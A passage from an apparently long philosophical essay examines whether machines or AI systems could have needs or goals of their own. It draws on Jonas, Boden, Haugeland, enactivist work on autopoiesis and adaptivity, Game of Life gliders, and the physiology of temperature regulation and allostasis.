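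Even if it succeeds, the argument establishes only that human beings have purposes. Jonas relied on evolution to extend this conclusion to other organisms. Since we descend from simpler creatures, he thought it implausible that purpose appeared all at once with us, and Hverven and Netland say that this puts the burden of proof on those who think it did. That burden seems fairly easy to meet. Human language also has an evolutionary history, but this doesn't lead anyone to conclude that bacteria have some language. The first cells also developed out of chemistry that was not alive, so continuity by itself gives no reason to stop at the cell. Jonas stopped there because of metabolism.

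### Machines at rest and organisms that must keep going

A machine exists whether or not it is running, so a family can switch off its cleaning robot for a month and come back to the same robot. Jonas argued that an organism exists only by continually taking in matter and energy, using them to renew its tissues and getting rid of the waste. A stone lasts because it keeps the same material, whereas a living body keeps its form while its material is replaced. The organism is therefore free of any particular batch of matter but always depends on getting more, a condition Jonas called "needful freedom". According to *Hans Jonas' Philosophy of the Organism*, he had already settled on freedom as the guiding idea for interpreting life in letters he wrote to his wife as a soldier during the war.

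He then moved from need to concern, arguing that an organism's existence can end at any moment and that its striving to stay alive shows that its life matters to it. Hverven and Netland trace this idea to Heidegger's concept of *Sorge*, or care, and point out that concern in this tradition need not be conscious. Concern in this sense is closer to being practically engaged with something than to worrying about it.

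"It needs this" is short for "it needs this in order to do that". A car needs petrol in order to drive, which matters to the driver. A bacterium needs sugar in order to go on existing, and Jonas claims that we don't have to find someone else to whom this matters. If he is right, there is a reason to say that survival is the bacterium's own goal, and that running out of sugar is bad for the bacterium itself.

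Jonas's contrast between machines, which can exist at rest, and organisms, which must keep renewing themselves, is less clean than he made it. Tardigrades, tiny animals that live in moss and water, can dry out and survive for years with almost no metabolism, and clinics store human embryos in liquid nitrogen, so some organisms can exist at rest too. A defender of Jonas can reply that they remain alive because they can resume renewing themselves, which a dead organism cannot do. That seems right, but a switched-off robot can also resume what it does. The argument then depends on what an organism does while it is active, rather than on the fact that it keeps going.

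A candle flame raises the opposite difficulty. It lasts only as long as wax and oxygen flow through it, yet hardly anyone thinks it has needs. Following later work by Di Paolo and colleagues, Hverven and Netland reply that there is no evidence so far that flames or tornados adaptively regulate their interactions with their surroundings. A bacterium does this when it swims toward sugar, but a flame doesn't burn more slowly to conserve the last of its wax. To have needs, then, it seems a thing must both exist through its own activity and adjust that activity to what it depends on.

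Engineers could cheaply build something that meets both conditions by wiring a thermostat to a small bomb that goes off if the electricity fails, and adding a circuit that starts a generator whenever the voltage drops. This thermostat exists only while it is running, and it regulates its own supply. It needs electricity to go on existing, but it would be strange if adding a bomb had given it interests. Jonas has a good answer, which is that the electricity prevents the explosion but does nothing to make or repair the thermostat, whereas a bacterium uses sugar to build its membrane and enzymes. The activity has to produce the thing that carries it out, a condition that the theory of autopoiesis later made central.

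That answer also limits his conclusion. If engineers built a machine that gathered materials and continually rebuilt its own parts from them, the argument would give no reason to deny that it had needs. The thesis that only living things have needs would then be false unless the machine were called alive, in which case the thesis would remain true partly because of what "living" now meant.

Di Paolo goes further and asks whether a machine could have purposes of its own without metabolism. He leaves this open because of a gap in Jonas's account of animals. Jonas explains how metabolism makes food valuable, but not whether sex and care for offspring also get their value from metabolism. Parents sometimes die to save their children, which is hard to explain by their own need to stay alive. If some animal values have another source, a machine might share that source without metabolising. Metabolism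 may therefore be one way to have needs, but nobody has shown that it is the only way.

The philosopher Renaud Barbaras makes a different objection, which Hverven and Netland discuss at length. He argues that from outside we observe only an exchange of chemicals, and that we project concern onto it because we know concern in ourselves. Jonas agreed that physics alone would never reveal concern. He argued that a god who knew the world only mathematically would see a stream of particles and miss the individual organism. We don't miss it, he thought, because we are alive ourselves, and "life can be known only by life". Hverven and Netland think this answers Barbaras, since Jonas never claimed to infer concern from the chemistry. But the answer makes the human body the standard for judging other organisms. Hverven and Netland also point out that Jonas tends to ascribe purpose to organisms to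 the degree that they resemble us. Resemblance is a poor guide to creatures as unlike us as bacteria. Sachs would rather keep the idea of need and drop this justification, because he thinks biologists can explain need by the way an organism's parts sustain one another.

### Boden's argument and the low battery

Margaret Boden applied the idea of need to AI in 2018. *Robot says*, an essay adapted from her lecture, opens with a Henry James character who discovers too late that nobody has ever really mattered to him. She writes that this makes him unlike other people but like AI systems, "for which nothing matters". In the lecture, she argued that a computer without needs would have no real goals, because people accept their particular goals only in relation to needs that most people share. She concluded that people and AI systems cannot truly collaborate.

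The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Robots won't take over the world because of their lack of emotions*, a summary of Boden's essay, lists food, shelter, warmth and sleep among the survival needs she meant, along with the hormones and neurotransmitters that help creatures meet them. Boden also counted the psychological needs described by Abraham Maslow. Her concept is therefore much wider than Jonas's, because it includes needs that bacteria don't have, such as the esteem of others, and some that contribute to human wellbeing but have little to do with staying alive.

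One reply to Boden compares a Roomba's low battery with human hunger. In both cases, falling reserves produce a signal that takes priority over other activities until the robot recharges or the person eats. If this pattern of control is all it takes to have a need, Boden's premise is false.

However, hunger and a low-battery signal differ in what happens when they go unanswered. A starving animal breaks down its fat, then its muscles, and eventually dies. A robot with a flat battery stands still until somebody carries it to the charger. A battery left flat for months may be ruined, but the owner can replace it. So the low battery resembles hunger as a signal, but the danger to the robot is much less serious than starvation is to the animal. According to O'Reilly's second-hand account, the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal expects computers to have desires unlike ours, such as for repair or fuel.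 A desire for repair would bring a machine closer to Jonas's organism than a desire for fuel would, if the machine could act on it.

Boden said that computers *can't* care, which is a stronger claim than her evidence supports. The blog post *Three rules for any article on AI* asks on what grounds anyone can say that a future AI won't have needs, and what is so special about silicon. The researcher Inman Harvey (2024) defends a narrower position, that AI developers have overwhelmingly set out to make tools for people to use, and that such tools have no motivations of their own. That may well be true of nearly everything built so far, but it leaves open what someone could build with a different aim.

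### Haugeland and giving a damn

Haugeland had reached a similar conclusion much earlier by thinking about language. In 1979 he said the trouble with artificial intelligence was that computers "don't give a damn". *The Prospects for AI*, a set of Lancaster University lecture notes on his paper, reproduces several of his examples. In one, a friend of his is walking around campus with her pet rat when a dog frightens it. The rat runs so far up the leg of her jeans that any movement might crush it. "Very sheepishly", she lets down her jeans, pulls out the rat and gets a round of applause.

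A translator putting "sheepish" into German must choose between words that suggest being simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland argued that only someone who appreciates how embarrassing the incident being described was can choose correctly. Appreciating embarrassment requires a sense of self that matters to the person and that an awkward situation can damage. He made the same argument about guilt and shame, and thought everyday conversation might depend on such things as much as literature does. A computer has no self of this kind, so on his view it could not understand ordinary language.

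This draws on Heidegger, who held that human beings are concerned with their own being in everything they do. Haugeland learned the idea from Hubert Dreyfus, a Berkeley philosopher and the best-known early critic of AI. Haugeland was one of Dreyfus's first doctoral students, according to the 2026 blog post *AI's Indifferent Intelligence*. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), a new edition of his 1972 book, Dreyfus argued that people's bodies, skills and needs already make some things in a situation stand out as relevant, without a search through a list of facts.

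Jonas extended Heidegger's idea of care to every living thing, complaining that Heidegger never traced it back to the body and its physical needs. Haugeland instead connected care with responsibility, which he regarded as distinctively human. In the 2006 interview he said that a computer cannot refuse to run whatever program has the highest priority, while a person can decide not to follow a rule. One reply is that a person who refuses for reasons of conscience is just following a higher-priority rule. Haugeland called this reply "absurd, and even vile", but gave little argument beyond insisting that taking responsibility means deciding who one is. His standard also excludes almost all animals, including the rat in the jeans, which plainly minded about the dog despite having no sense of responsibility.

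### Language models that pass Haugeland's test

Haugeland chose language because it offered a clear test, which is whether a machine can answer the questions that competent people could answer after reading the same text. Current language models can do this with stories like the one about the rat, and can translate them. At least one step in his argument must therefore be wrong, unless the models have selves with something at stake. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* presents this as a dilemma for everyone who ties meaning to a living body: either language models can make sense of things without one, or fluent language never required making sense of things.

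Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, defends Haugeland by distinguishing two views of how care relates to understanding. On an additive view, understanding is a collection of abilities, and caring is one more item that a system may have or lack. On the transformative view, which Lemelin attributes to Haugeland, caring changes what all the other abilities are, so nothing a system does counts as understanding unless it cares and can take responsibility. This view is consistent, but it means that a program's performance with language cannot test whether it understands. Fluent translation is then not evidence against Haugeland, but the dismal failures of earlier programs should never have counted as evidence for him either.

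Other researchers use "understanding" in a way that does not require care. Chen, Grimm and colleagues write in *Machine understanding* that large language models appear to have some understanding of language. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) finds forms of internal organisation that could support something like understanding, although the models, unlike people, run many dissimilar mechanisms in parallel. Neither finding indicates that a model has anything to lose.

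On that question Jonas is more useful than Haugeland, because his contrast between running and resting does not depend on how well a machine talks. A language model is mainly a large file of numbers fixed during training. Answering questions neither wears out the numbers nor renews them, so they stay the same whether a million people use the model today or nobody uses it for a year. By Jonas's standard, the model does not need to be used, however well it writes about hunger. *AI's Indifferent Intelligence* leaves open whether something without a vulnerable body could care, and asks whether it would be wise to build something that cares, since it might not care about the same things as its makers.

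### Need without feeling

Boden denied that computers have needs, and she also wrote that a computer's goals are "empty of feeling", a remark quoted in her 2025 New York Times obituary, *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88*. These claims are easy to confuse but separate, since a patient under general anaesthetic needs oxygen without feeling anything, and a tree needs water whether or not trees feel. If engineers built a machine that had needs, they would still not know whether it felt them.

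Of the five claims that "it cares" can express, need is most relevant to the third, that survival is the system's own goal, and the fourth, that threats are bad for it and move it to act. Hverven and Netland find two corresponding steps in Jonas. The first is that an organism is the purpose of its own self-production. The second is that this purpose is somehow manifest to the organism, which gives it a point of view. Metabolism supports the first step much better than the second. It explains why a shortage of sugar harms a bacterium, but not why the bacterium would have a point of view. Jonas nevertheless wrote that there is no purpose without "inwardness", which he thought began with the first living things.

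Jonas was more cautious about the idea of one's own death. Di Paolo explains that for Jonas, only human beings can form an image of themselves and treat their lives as something to shape, so only they know they are mortal. The embarrassment in Haugeland's story also depends on such an image. The woman with the rat worried about how she looked to the people watching, although her life was never in danger.

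## Arguments that a self-producing system has goals of its own

Jonas based need on metabolism, but he did not say how a system's parts must be related for the system to count as producing itself. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined this relation in the early 1970s. They called it autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "making", and held that it is what makes a cell alive. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* (2020), the cognitive scientist Randall Beer divides the definition into two conditions. A network of processes must produce components whose interactions keep the network going, and it must build and maintain its own boundary.

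### How a cell makes itself

A bacterium meets both conditions. Its enzymes break down food and use the products to make proteins, nucleic acids and the lipids that go into its membrane. Metabolism in turn depends on the membrane, which keeps the enzymes close to the chemicals they work on. Proteins set in the membrane let nutrients in, pass waste out and control the balance of salts. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, adds that a new protein has to fold into the right shape before it works, and that it folds properly only in the kind of fluid that this traffic across the membrane maintains.

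A container of chemical reactions is self-producing, or autopoietic, only if the reactions help renew its walls. In *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells*, Shirt-Ediss (2016) criticises origin-of-life research for treating cells as chemical networks in "lipid bags". The earliest compartments on Earth may have hosted reactions without being able to make lipids. If so, their contents did nothing to renew their walls, and they were not yet autopoietic.

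### From self-production to norms

Enactivists, who think that minds grow out of the way living bodies sustain themselves, use autopoiesis, or self-production, to explain how something can be good or bad for an organism. If a bacterium's interior becomes too acidic, its enzymes slow down. If they slow down enough, the cell can no longer repair its membrane, and it falls apart. The cell's processes and what they need, rather than a designer or user, determine which conditions let its organisation continue and which end it. Enactivists conclude that a condition is good for the system if it sustains this organisation and bad if it undermines it.

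Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde argue in *Defining Agency* (2009) that there is something a bacterium ought to do for the sake of its own existence, whatever an observer may think. They infer this from a comparison with planets. A planet and a bacterium both have to follow the laws of nature, but the bacterium can fail to keep itself going.

The step from "it needs this to continue" to "this is good for it" is doubtful. Rusting needs moisture to continue, but nobody thinks moisture is good for rust. An enactivist can answer that rusting does not produce the iron or the moisture, whereas a bacterium's activity produces much of what that activity depends on. This difference explains why any standard of good and bad would be the bacterium's own, but it doesn't prove that there is one.

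### Why Di Paolo added adaptivity

Even if autopoiesis gives a system a norm, the norm is crude. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, pointed out that a system either keeps its organisation or loses it. A well-fed bacterium and a starving one are equally autopoietic until the starving one dies, so the definition cannot account for illness or recovery. A system might also survive a disturbance just because it is robust, without distinguishing dangerous changes from harmless ones.

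Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity. An adaptive system detects when it is drifting toward the limits of what it can survive, and acts to slow or reverse the drift before it reaches them. Suppose a cell dies when its energy reserve *R* falls to zero. Under autopoiesis alone, the only distinction is between being alive (*R* > 0) and being dead (*R* = 0). At the same low reserve, an adaptive cell behaves differently depending on whether *R* is falling or rising. It can therefore be doing badly while still alive, and can act to improve its condition.

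The cell does not have to detect the limit itself. *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, 2024) cites earlier models of agents that stay alive by tracking a substitute, though this can make their behaviour more fragile. A bacterium that swims toward sugar similarly tracks a substitute, because sugar outside the cell usually leads to a fuller reserve inside it. Barandiaran and Moreno argue that adaptivity also requires a regulatory subsystem that can work partly independently of the metabolism it regulates.

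A thermostat also detects and corrects drift, so this ability cannot by itself give a system goals of its own. The theory needs self-production to explain whose survival is at stake, and adaptivity to explain how a threat leads the system to act.

### Precariousness and the conditions for agency

Enactivists also say that living systems are precarious. In *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) use this term to mean that a system's component processes would tend to run down without the rest of the network, even if physical conditions were otherwise the same. The stones of an arch hold one another up, but a stone that falls out is still a stone. An enzyme taken out of a cell, by contrast, may work for a while in a test tube, but eventually it degrades and nothing replaces it.

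Barandiaran and colleagues use this idea to separate agents from things that merely move. They give three conditions:

- **Individuality.** The system distinguishes itself from its surroundings through its own activity. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody groups them together.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system is, at least some of the time, the active source of what happens between it and its surroundings.
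- **Normativity.** The system regulates this activity according to norms of its own, and can fail to meet them.

They then apply the conditions to five cases.

| Case | Individual | Active source | Own norm | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell that takes in water by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
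| Kitten that its mother warms | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium that swims toward food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Asymmetry is the hardest condition to define. Requiring the agent to supply the energy would exclude a gliding bird, which gets most of its energy from the wind. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow classed a soaring bird as passive for this reason in 1943, but Barandiaran and colleagues think it acts. Defining asymmetry by statistical influence does not work well either, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it interact with gravity and the air in almost the same way.

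Barandiaran and colleagues instead write the relation as three equations:

- d*S*/d*t* = *F*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)
- d*E*/d*t* = *G*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)
- Δ*p* = *H*<sub>T</sub>(*S*), where *p* is part of *Q*

*S* is the state of the system, *E* is the state of its environment, and *Q* is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The equations for *S* and *E* are symmetrical, but the last equation introduces an asymmetry because in it the system changes some of those conditions, *p*, during a limited time *T*. The diver's muscles end the contact with the rock, and gravity then pulls the diver down. A crumbling cliff would also change the conditions, but only by accident, while an agent changes them systematically and repeatedly.

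Something can be good for an animal, as in the kitten's case, even when the animal does not bring it about. A cleaning robot, by contrast, moves itself around the room, but its designer decided what belongs to it and what counts as doing well. Barandiaran and colleagues say that people usually call robots agents because the parts hold together and the whole does something an observer finds useful.

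### A glider in the Game of Life

Nobody can list every condition that a real cell would survive, so Beer studies the problem in a simpler setting, the Game of Life, a simulation that the mathematician John Conway invented. Each square on a grid is either on or off. At every step, a square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is off turns on if exactly three are. All other squares are off at the next step.

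A glider is a pattern of five "on" squares that moves across the grid. Here # means on and a dot means off:

```
Step 0   Step 1   Step 2   Step 3   Step 4
.#..     ....     ....     ....     ....
..#.     #.#.     ..#.     .#..     ..#.
###.     .##.     #.#.     ..##     ...#
....     .#..     .##.     .##.     .###
```

After four steps the same shape has moved one square down and one to the right. Only one of the five original squares is still part of it, so the form persists while its parts change, as Jonas said of organisms. Beer also counts the 17 "off" squares that touch the pattern as part of the glider, because they form its boundary. According to *Recursive Distinctioning* (2016), gliders arise naturally from small random selections of squares.

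Some disturbances destroy a glider. Suppose an extra square is on at step 0, just beyond the right-hand end of the second row. Two squares that would have stayed off now have three "on" neighbours, so they turn on, and at step 1 the pattern is no longer a glider. If the extra square instead touches the top left corner of the frame from outside, it turns off at the next step and the glider carries on.

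Beer and colleagues worked out what happens to a glider for every possible arrangement of the two rings of squares around it, a region of 78 squares including the glider. The glider survives the next step in about 183 trillion arrangements and perishes in about 144 quadrillion, so roughly one in 800 is safe. Most of these arrangements are crowded, but on an empty grid a glider would go on forever. They derived the limits on the glider's survival from a network of 352 processes. In each process, the surrounding squares cause a square to turn on, turn off or stay as it is. The network's 5,912 links show how the result of one process makes another possible.

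The glider example weakens the argument that a system has no needs because it only follows rules. Every square follows the same fixed rule whether the glider survives or breaks up, and that rule does not mention gliders. Although the rule determines every detail, what a glider can survive depends on how its parts sustain one another. Beer and colleagues contrast this with the usual practice in simulations, where a programmer declares a model cell dead once some chemical falls below a chosen level.

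But this doesn't give the glider a goal. It cannot detect or avoid the squares in the outer ring that help determine whether it survives, so in Di Paolo's terms it is not adaptive. Autopoiesis is also easy to achieve on the grid. *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) reports that Beer's analysis counts even a motionless block of four squares as autopoietic, since each square stays on because the other three are on. If self-production were enough for having a good of one's own, the block would have one, which is a strong reason to accept Di Paolo's amendment.

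A glider is also less fragile than a cell in some respects. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. They argue that each depends on which features of a system are hardwired from the start and which emerge and would disintegrate without upkeep. A glider never has to repair its grid or rule because they don't wear out, whereas a cell has to replace its enzymes as they do. Gaul (2025), in *Biological Organisation and Viability*, extends the method to a continuous version of the Game of Life and sketches how it would apply to the bacterium *E. coli*, whose organisation would determine how much membrane damage it could survive.

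### Organisms, machines and algorithms

The philosopher Daniel Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms*, uses self-production to distinguish two kinds of purposiveness. An organism is intrinsically purposive because it works to maintain its own organisation, whereas a machine is extrinsically purposive because it works toward an end that benefits its maker or user. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Peter McLaughlin, an elephant's heart pumps blood for the good of the elephant, while the pump in an air conditioner helps the air conditioner to run, which is good for its owner. Nicholson concludes that a machine as a whole has a function, but that in an organism only the parts do.

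This conclusion relies on the organisational account of function, on which a part's function is its contribution to maintaining the system it belongs to. The main rival is the evolutionary account, on which a heart's function is whatever past hearts did that led natural selection to preserve them. On the organisational account, even a laboratory-made cat's heart would have a function, pumping blood, from its first beat. Nicholson prefers this account partly because physiologists talk about functions without studying their history.

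Jaeger argues that organisms differ from algorithms, including language models, in three ways. Organisms manufacture themselves and can therefore set their own goals, while people supply an algorithm's instructions, objectives, data and computing environment. Organisms are embodied, meaning that their code and chemistry are inseparable, while computers keep software as separate from hardware as possible. Organisms also live in a "large world", where information is scarce and many problems have no clear definition, while algorithms operate on well-defined data in a "small world".

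Self-manufacture is the difference that matters most to whether survival is a system's own goal. Embodiment supports this point, because a program's computations do not normally repair the chip it runs on. The contrast between large and small worlds is about ability. Jaeger inferred from it that algorithms could not deal with ambiguity or double meanings, which language models now handle routinely. But his claim about goals does not depend on that prediction, because a program could solve every problem people gave it and still have nothing at stake.

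In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) proposed separate conditions for properties that Jaeger and others tend to group together. A system is autonomous if it regenerates the structures that channel its own processes, such as enzymes and membranes. It is goal-directed if its upkeep is biased toward staying viable. It is an agent if it also adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what might happen. They want such descriptions to be testable by experiment. To test for goal-directedness, a researcher could disturb a system and see whether it tends to restore what it needs to survive. They accept Nicholson's distinction but deny that intrinsic purpose alone separates every organism from every possible machine.

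### Flames, storms and the observer's label

Candle flames and storms are a problem for this theory, as flames were for Jonas's. If self-maintenance is enough to give a system a norm, then a hurricane has one, because it draws in the warm, moist air that powers it. The chemist Ilya Prigogine called structures like these "dissipative structures", meaning that a flow of energy or matter maintains them. *Motility at the origin of life* (2013) reviews an argument by Nathaniel Virgo that simple chemical patterns of this kind share many properties with organisms.

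As with need, the usual reply is that a flame does not regulate itself, so it isn't adaptive in Di Paolo's terms. It also doesn't make the wick that holds it in place. López-Díaz and Gershenson add that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable behaviour, although the norms for their persistence have different origins. These replies exclude flames, but borderline cases may remain. *Motility at the origin of life* suggests that a model of life's beginnings could start from self-sustaining chemical individuals with no compartment around them. If some moved in ways that helped them last, it would be hard to say whether they had goals.

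A deflationist can accept all of this biology and say that the norm is only the observer's label. The cell continues or it doesn't, and people call continuing "success". The glider gives this objection some support. Beer and colleagues count a glider as destroyed if anything disrupts its organisation, even briefly. They admit that the limits on what a glider can survive would be different if they had treated immediate re-formation as survival. The observer therefore has some choice about what counts as survival, but once that choice is made, it is a matter of fact which disturbances are fatal.

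Di Paolo and Iizuka discuss a broader version of the objection, that because everything obeys the laws of physics, a system's "own laws" can only be a convenient way of talking. They reply that we reliably experience both a lawful physical world and purposes in ourselves and others, and that it is too soon to choose between them. They are mostly asking for patience here, not refuting the objection. Their definition of autonomy is a better answer, because it depends on whether one process in a system makes another possible, which experimenters can check. The deflationist can accept the experimental results and still object to the word "good".

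### Evolution as an outside source of goals

According to Jaeger, an organism's primary goal is to stay alive, and nobody gave it that goal. A critic might answer that natural selection in effect did, so a bacterium's goals come from outside just as a robot's do.

Di Paolo and Iizuka can resist this because they think autonomy depends on whether a system can regenerate itself, not on whether its rules came from inside or outside. A bacterium inherits its genes, but it continually rebuilds the cell that reads them, while a robot does nothing comparable with its code or its wheels.

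Evolved behaviour that kills the individual is harder to explain. A honeybee worker that stings a mammal usually dies. The sting does what it is for on the evolutionary account, but on the organisational account it looks like a failure by the bee's own standard. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice by its benefit to offspring, relatives or other members of the species, but that evolutionary explanation doesn't make the sting good for the bee. Nicholson points out that it is hard to decide whether an insect colony is a population or a single organism. If the colony is the system that maintains itself, the sting may serve the colony's goal. Biologists would then have to identify the self-producing system before they could say whose goal a behaviour serves.

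### Machines that produce their own parts

The theory does not require a self-producing system to be natural. Di Paolo and Iizuka see no contradiction in artificial autonomy, provided that designers create conditions in which a system can form and sustain itself, rather than specifying the finished system. They worded their definition so that a system could satisfy it without metabolism. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk notes that the conditions for agency in *Defining Agency* do not mention being alive. She uses enactivist ideas to argue that some groups, and some combinations of people and machines, can be autonomous agents.

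In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, the engineer Ali Hossaini (2025) argues that machines which gathered their own energy and produced their own replacements could spread like an invasive species without being intelligent. He recommends engineering standards that would stop machines from harvesting energy directly from their surroundings. His argument combines self-maintenance with reproduction, but a system can have one without the other. A machine that builds copies of itself may do nothing to repair its own body, and a mule maintains itself although it is almost always sterile. Self-repair matters more than copying in deciding whether a machine has goals of its own.

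Jaeger's argument does not rule out a machine with goals of its own. He says an algorithm always acts on behalf of somebody else, but a machine that continually rebuilt its own body would be a physical system that used algorithms, much as an animal uses its nervous system. Jaeger predicts that general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come from a biological laboratory. López-Díaz and Gershenson note that nobody can yet build even a fully autonomous cell from scratch.

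### Norms without feeling

A system can have needs and norms of its own without feeling them. Jaeger says the agency he attributes to all organisms requires no cognition or intention. Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions only require an agent to regulate what it does by its own norms, though they also write that its interactions make some "sense" for the agent itself, which could suggest an inner point of view.

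The goals a person feels can also conflict with the body's norm of staying alive. A hunger striker cares intensely about a cause and refuses the food needed to survive. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for norms that people acquire through their psychological and cultural lives and that need not be directly tied to biological survival. The theory can describe the conflict, but it does not explain why refusing food feels like anything to the striker when a starving bacterium may feel nothing.

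## How organisms regulate themselves and what the thermostat comparison omits

How organisms keep themselves within survivable limits partly determines whether it is misleading to call them thermostats. Body temperature is a good first example because textbooks have long explained its regulation by comparing it to a heating system.

### Body temperature without a master thermostat

Imeri (2017), in *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system*, says he used to teach medical students in Milan that a control centre in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, regulates body temperature the way a thermostat regulates the temperature of a room. He thought this was one of the easiest topics in physiology until he found out that some specialists no longer believed that account.

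In *Thermoregulation* (2007), Romanovsky explains that most temperature sensors in the brain respond to warmth, while most of those in the skin respond to cold. Overheating is the greater danger, since normal body temperature is only a few degrees below the upper limit for survival but a few tens of degrees above the lower one. There are also sensors in the gullet, the stomach and the large veins of the abdomen. Skin sensors fire most strongly while the temperature is changing, so in principle they can trigger a response before the core of the body has cooled. In *The thermoregulation system and how it works* (2018), Romanovsky says that behaviour uses this kind of early warning but sweating and shivering do not.

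Romanovsky proposes that separate loops, not a single controller, regulate body temperature. Each way of warming or cooling the body has its own sensors and nerve pathways, and starts at its own combination of skin and core temperatures. The body therefore doesn't have to calculate an overall temperature or compare it with a reference value. The loops stay coordinated because each one changes the temperature that the others respond to. Imeri adds that the responses that use less energy start first. Blood vessels in the skin narrow as soon as the body cools a little, and shivering, which uses much more energy, begins only if that isn't enough. He compares body temperature to a cane stuck loosely in the ground, with ropes pulling it in different directions.

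There is good evidence that the front part of the hypothalamus matters more than other brain regions in controlling body temperature. *Calcitonin gene-related peptide alters the firing rates*, a study of hypothalamic neurons, reports that warming this region causes general heat loss and cooling it makes the animal produce heat. About 30% of the neurons there fire faster when they get warmer, and these neurons also respond to the temperature of the skin and spinal cord. These findings are consistent with a central controller, but also with many separate loops running through the same region, and the same study notes that stimulating particular sites in the brainstem can set off individual responses. *Temperature modulates PVN pre-sympathetic neurones* (2023) still describes how the brain coordinates these responses as unresolved.

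In *Revisiting concepts of thermal physiology*, Mitchell, Fuller and colleagues (2025) defend negative feedback and want to keep the term "set point", but they give each response its own set point, the body temperature at which it starts. They argue that the system works toward a balance between heat gained and heat lost, at whatever temperature that balance occurs, rather than toward a target temperature.

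Suppose, using invented figures, that sweating starts at 37 °C and removes an extra 200 watts of heat for every degree above that. If exercise adds 100 watts of heat, the body warms to 37.5 °C, where sweating removes 100 watts, and stays there for as long as the exercise lasts. Harder exercise that adds 200 watts raises it to 38 °C. The feedback works perfectly in both cases, but the temperature does not return to 37 °C during the exercise because sweating would stop there.

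An animal can have a steady temperature without regulating it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the core temperature of the Antarctic icefish varies less than that of large mammals, because the fish lives in sea water that is always just below 0 °C.

### Fever

Fever is the best argument for a single set point. A marathon runner and a flu patient may both have a temperature of 38 °C, but the runner sweats while the patient, whose fever is still rising, shivers. *Integrating reflex, feedback, and prediction* (2026), an article on teaching physiology, gives the usual explanation. Immune signals lead the brain to produce prostaglandin E2, which in effect raises the target from 37 to 39 °C. A body at 37 °C is now too cold, so it shivers and narrows the blood vessels in the skin until it reaches 39 °C.

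Romanovsky can also explain the shivering. On his account, the illness raises the thresholds of the separate loops, which raises the temperature at which they balance. More recently, Blomqvist (2024), in *Prostaglandin E2 production in the brainstem parabrachial nucleus facilitates the febrile response*, reports that prostaglandin E2 also acts on a relay in the brainstem that passes on temperature signals from the spinal cord. This seems to hold back the sweating and other heat defences that would otherwise end a fever before it developed. The finding fits both the theory that several loops change in several places and the theory that a single controller receives altered signals, as when someone puts a cold cloth on a thermostat.

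During a fever, the body defends a temperature that it would normally try to bring down. Fever helps immune cells multiply and kill pathogens, but it can reach 41 °C, not far below the 42 to 43 °C that Cannon considered dangerous. The body gives up some of its safety margin against heat to fight an infection. Its own immune system raises the target temperature, whereas a householder who turns up a thermostat changes the target from outside.

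### Allostasis

Targets also change without illness. Mitchell and colleagues report that core temperature rises and falls over the day by up to about 2 °C in healthy large mammals and closer to 3 °C in birds and smaller mammals. In 1988 Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer introduced the word "allostasis" for regulation that anticipates needs and adjusts the target values to suit them. *Stratodynamics* (2026), a theoretical paper that reviews their work, gives several examples: the hormone cortisol rises before a person wakes, blood pressure rises before exertion, and the pancreas can start to release insulin when a person sees or smells food.

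The insulin example is the hardest to explain by error correction. Insulin lowers blood sugar, and someone about to eat lunch probably has rather low blood sugar, so a controller that only corrected the present error would release less insulin. Releasing more before the meal makes sense because sugar from the food will soon enter the blood. If the meal doesn't come, the prediction was wrong and the body has to correct the results. *Embodied cognition and circular causality*, a paper on autonomy in living and artificial agents, explains the early release by signals from parts of the brain involved in planning, which can override the signals of a present error.

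Bodily needs can also conflict. A person running in hot weather cools down by sweating and by sending more blood to the skin. But sweating uses up water, and blood in the skin is not available to the muscles. *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance* (2026) notes that dehydration and strain on the heart change how well these cooling responses work. A badly dehydrated runner cannot keep both temperature and blood volume at their best values. *Biological Prescience*, a review of anticipation in organisms, treats such trade-offs as a reason to doubt that homeostasis requires unchanging set points.

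Sterling later argued that allostasis should replace the concept of homeostasis. *A Copernican Approach to Brain Advancement*, which is sympathetic to him, reports the main objection, that Bernard and Cannon already knew that healthy values vary. Some critics therefore doubt that the new word adds anything, and many researchers now instead distinguish "reactive" from "predictive" homeostasis. The critics are probably right about Cannon, who had a range in mind. But the dispute is mostly about terminology, since hardly anyone denies that bodies anticipate their needs.

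A programmable thermostat warms the house before the family gets up, much as cortisol rises before waking, so anticipation does not separate organisms from machines. A more important difference is that an organism sometimes has to let one variable get worse to protect another. An ordinary thermostat never has to do this because it controls only one variable.

### How a bacterium adapts to a constant background

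Bacteria regulate themselves without a brain, and biologists understand one of their mechanisms well enough to write it as an equation. *Escherichia coli* swims by turning its flagella, long threads driven by tiny motors. When the motors turn counter-clockwise, the cell swims fairly straight, which biologists call a run. When they turn clockwise, the cell tumbles and then points in a new direction.

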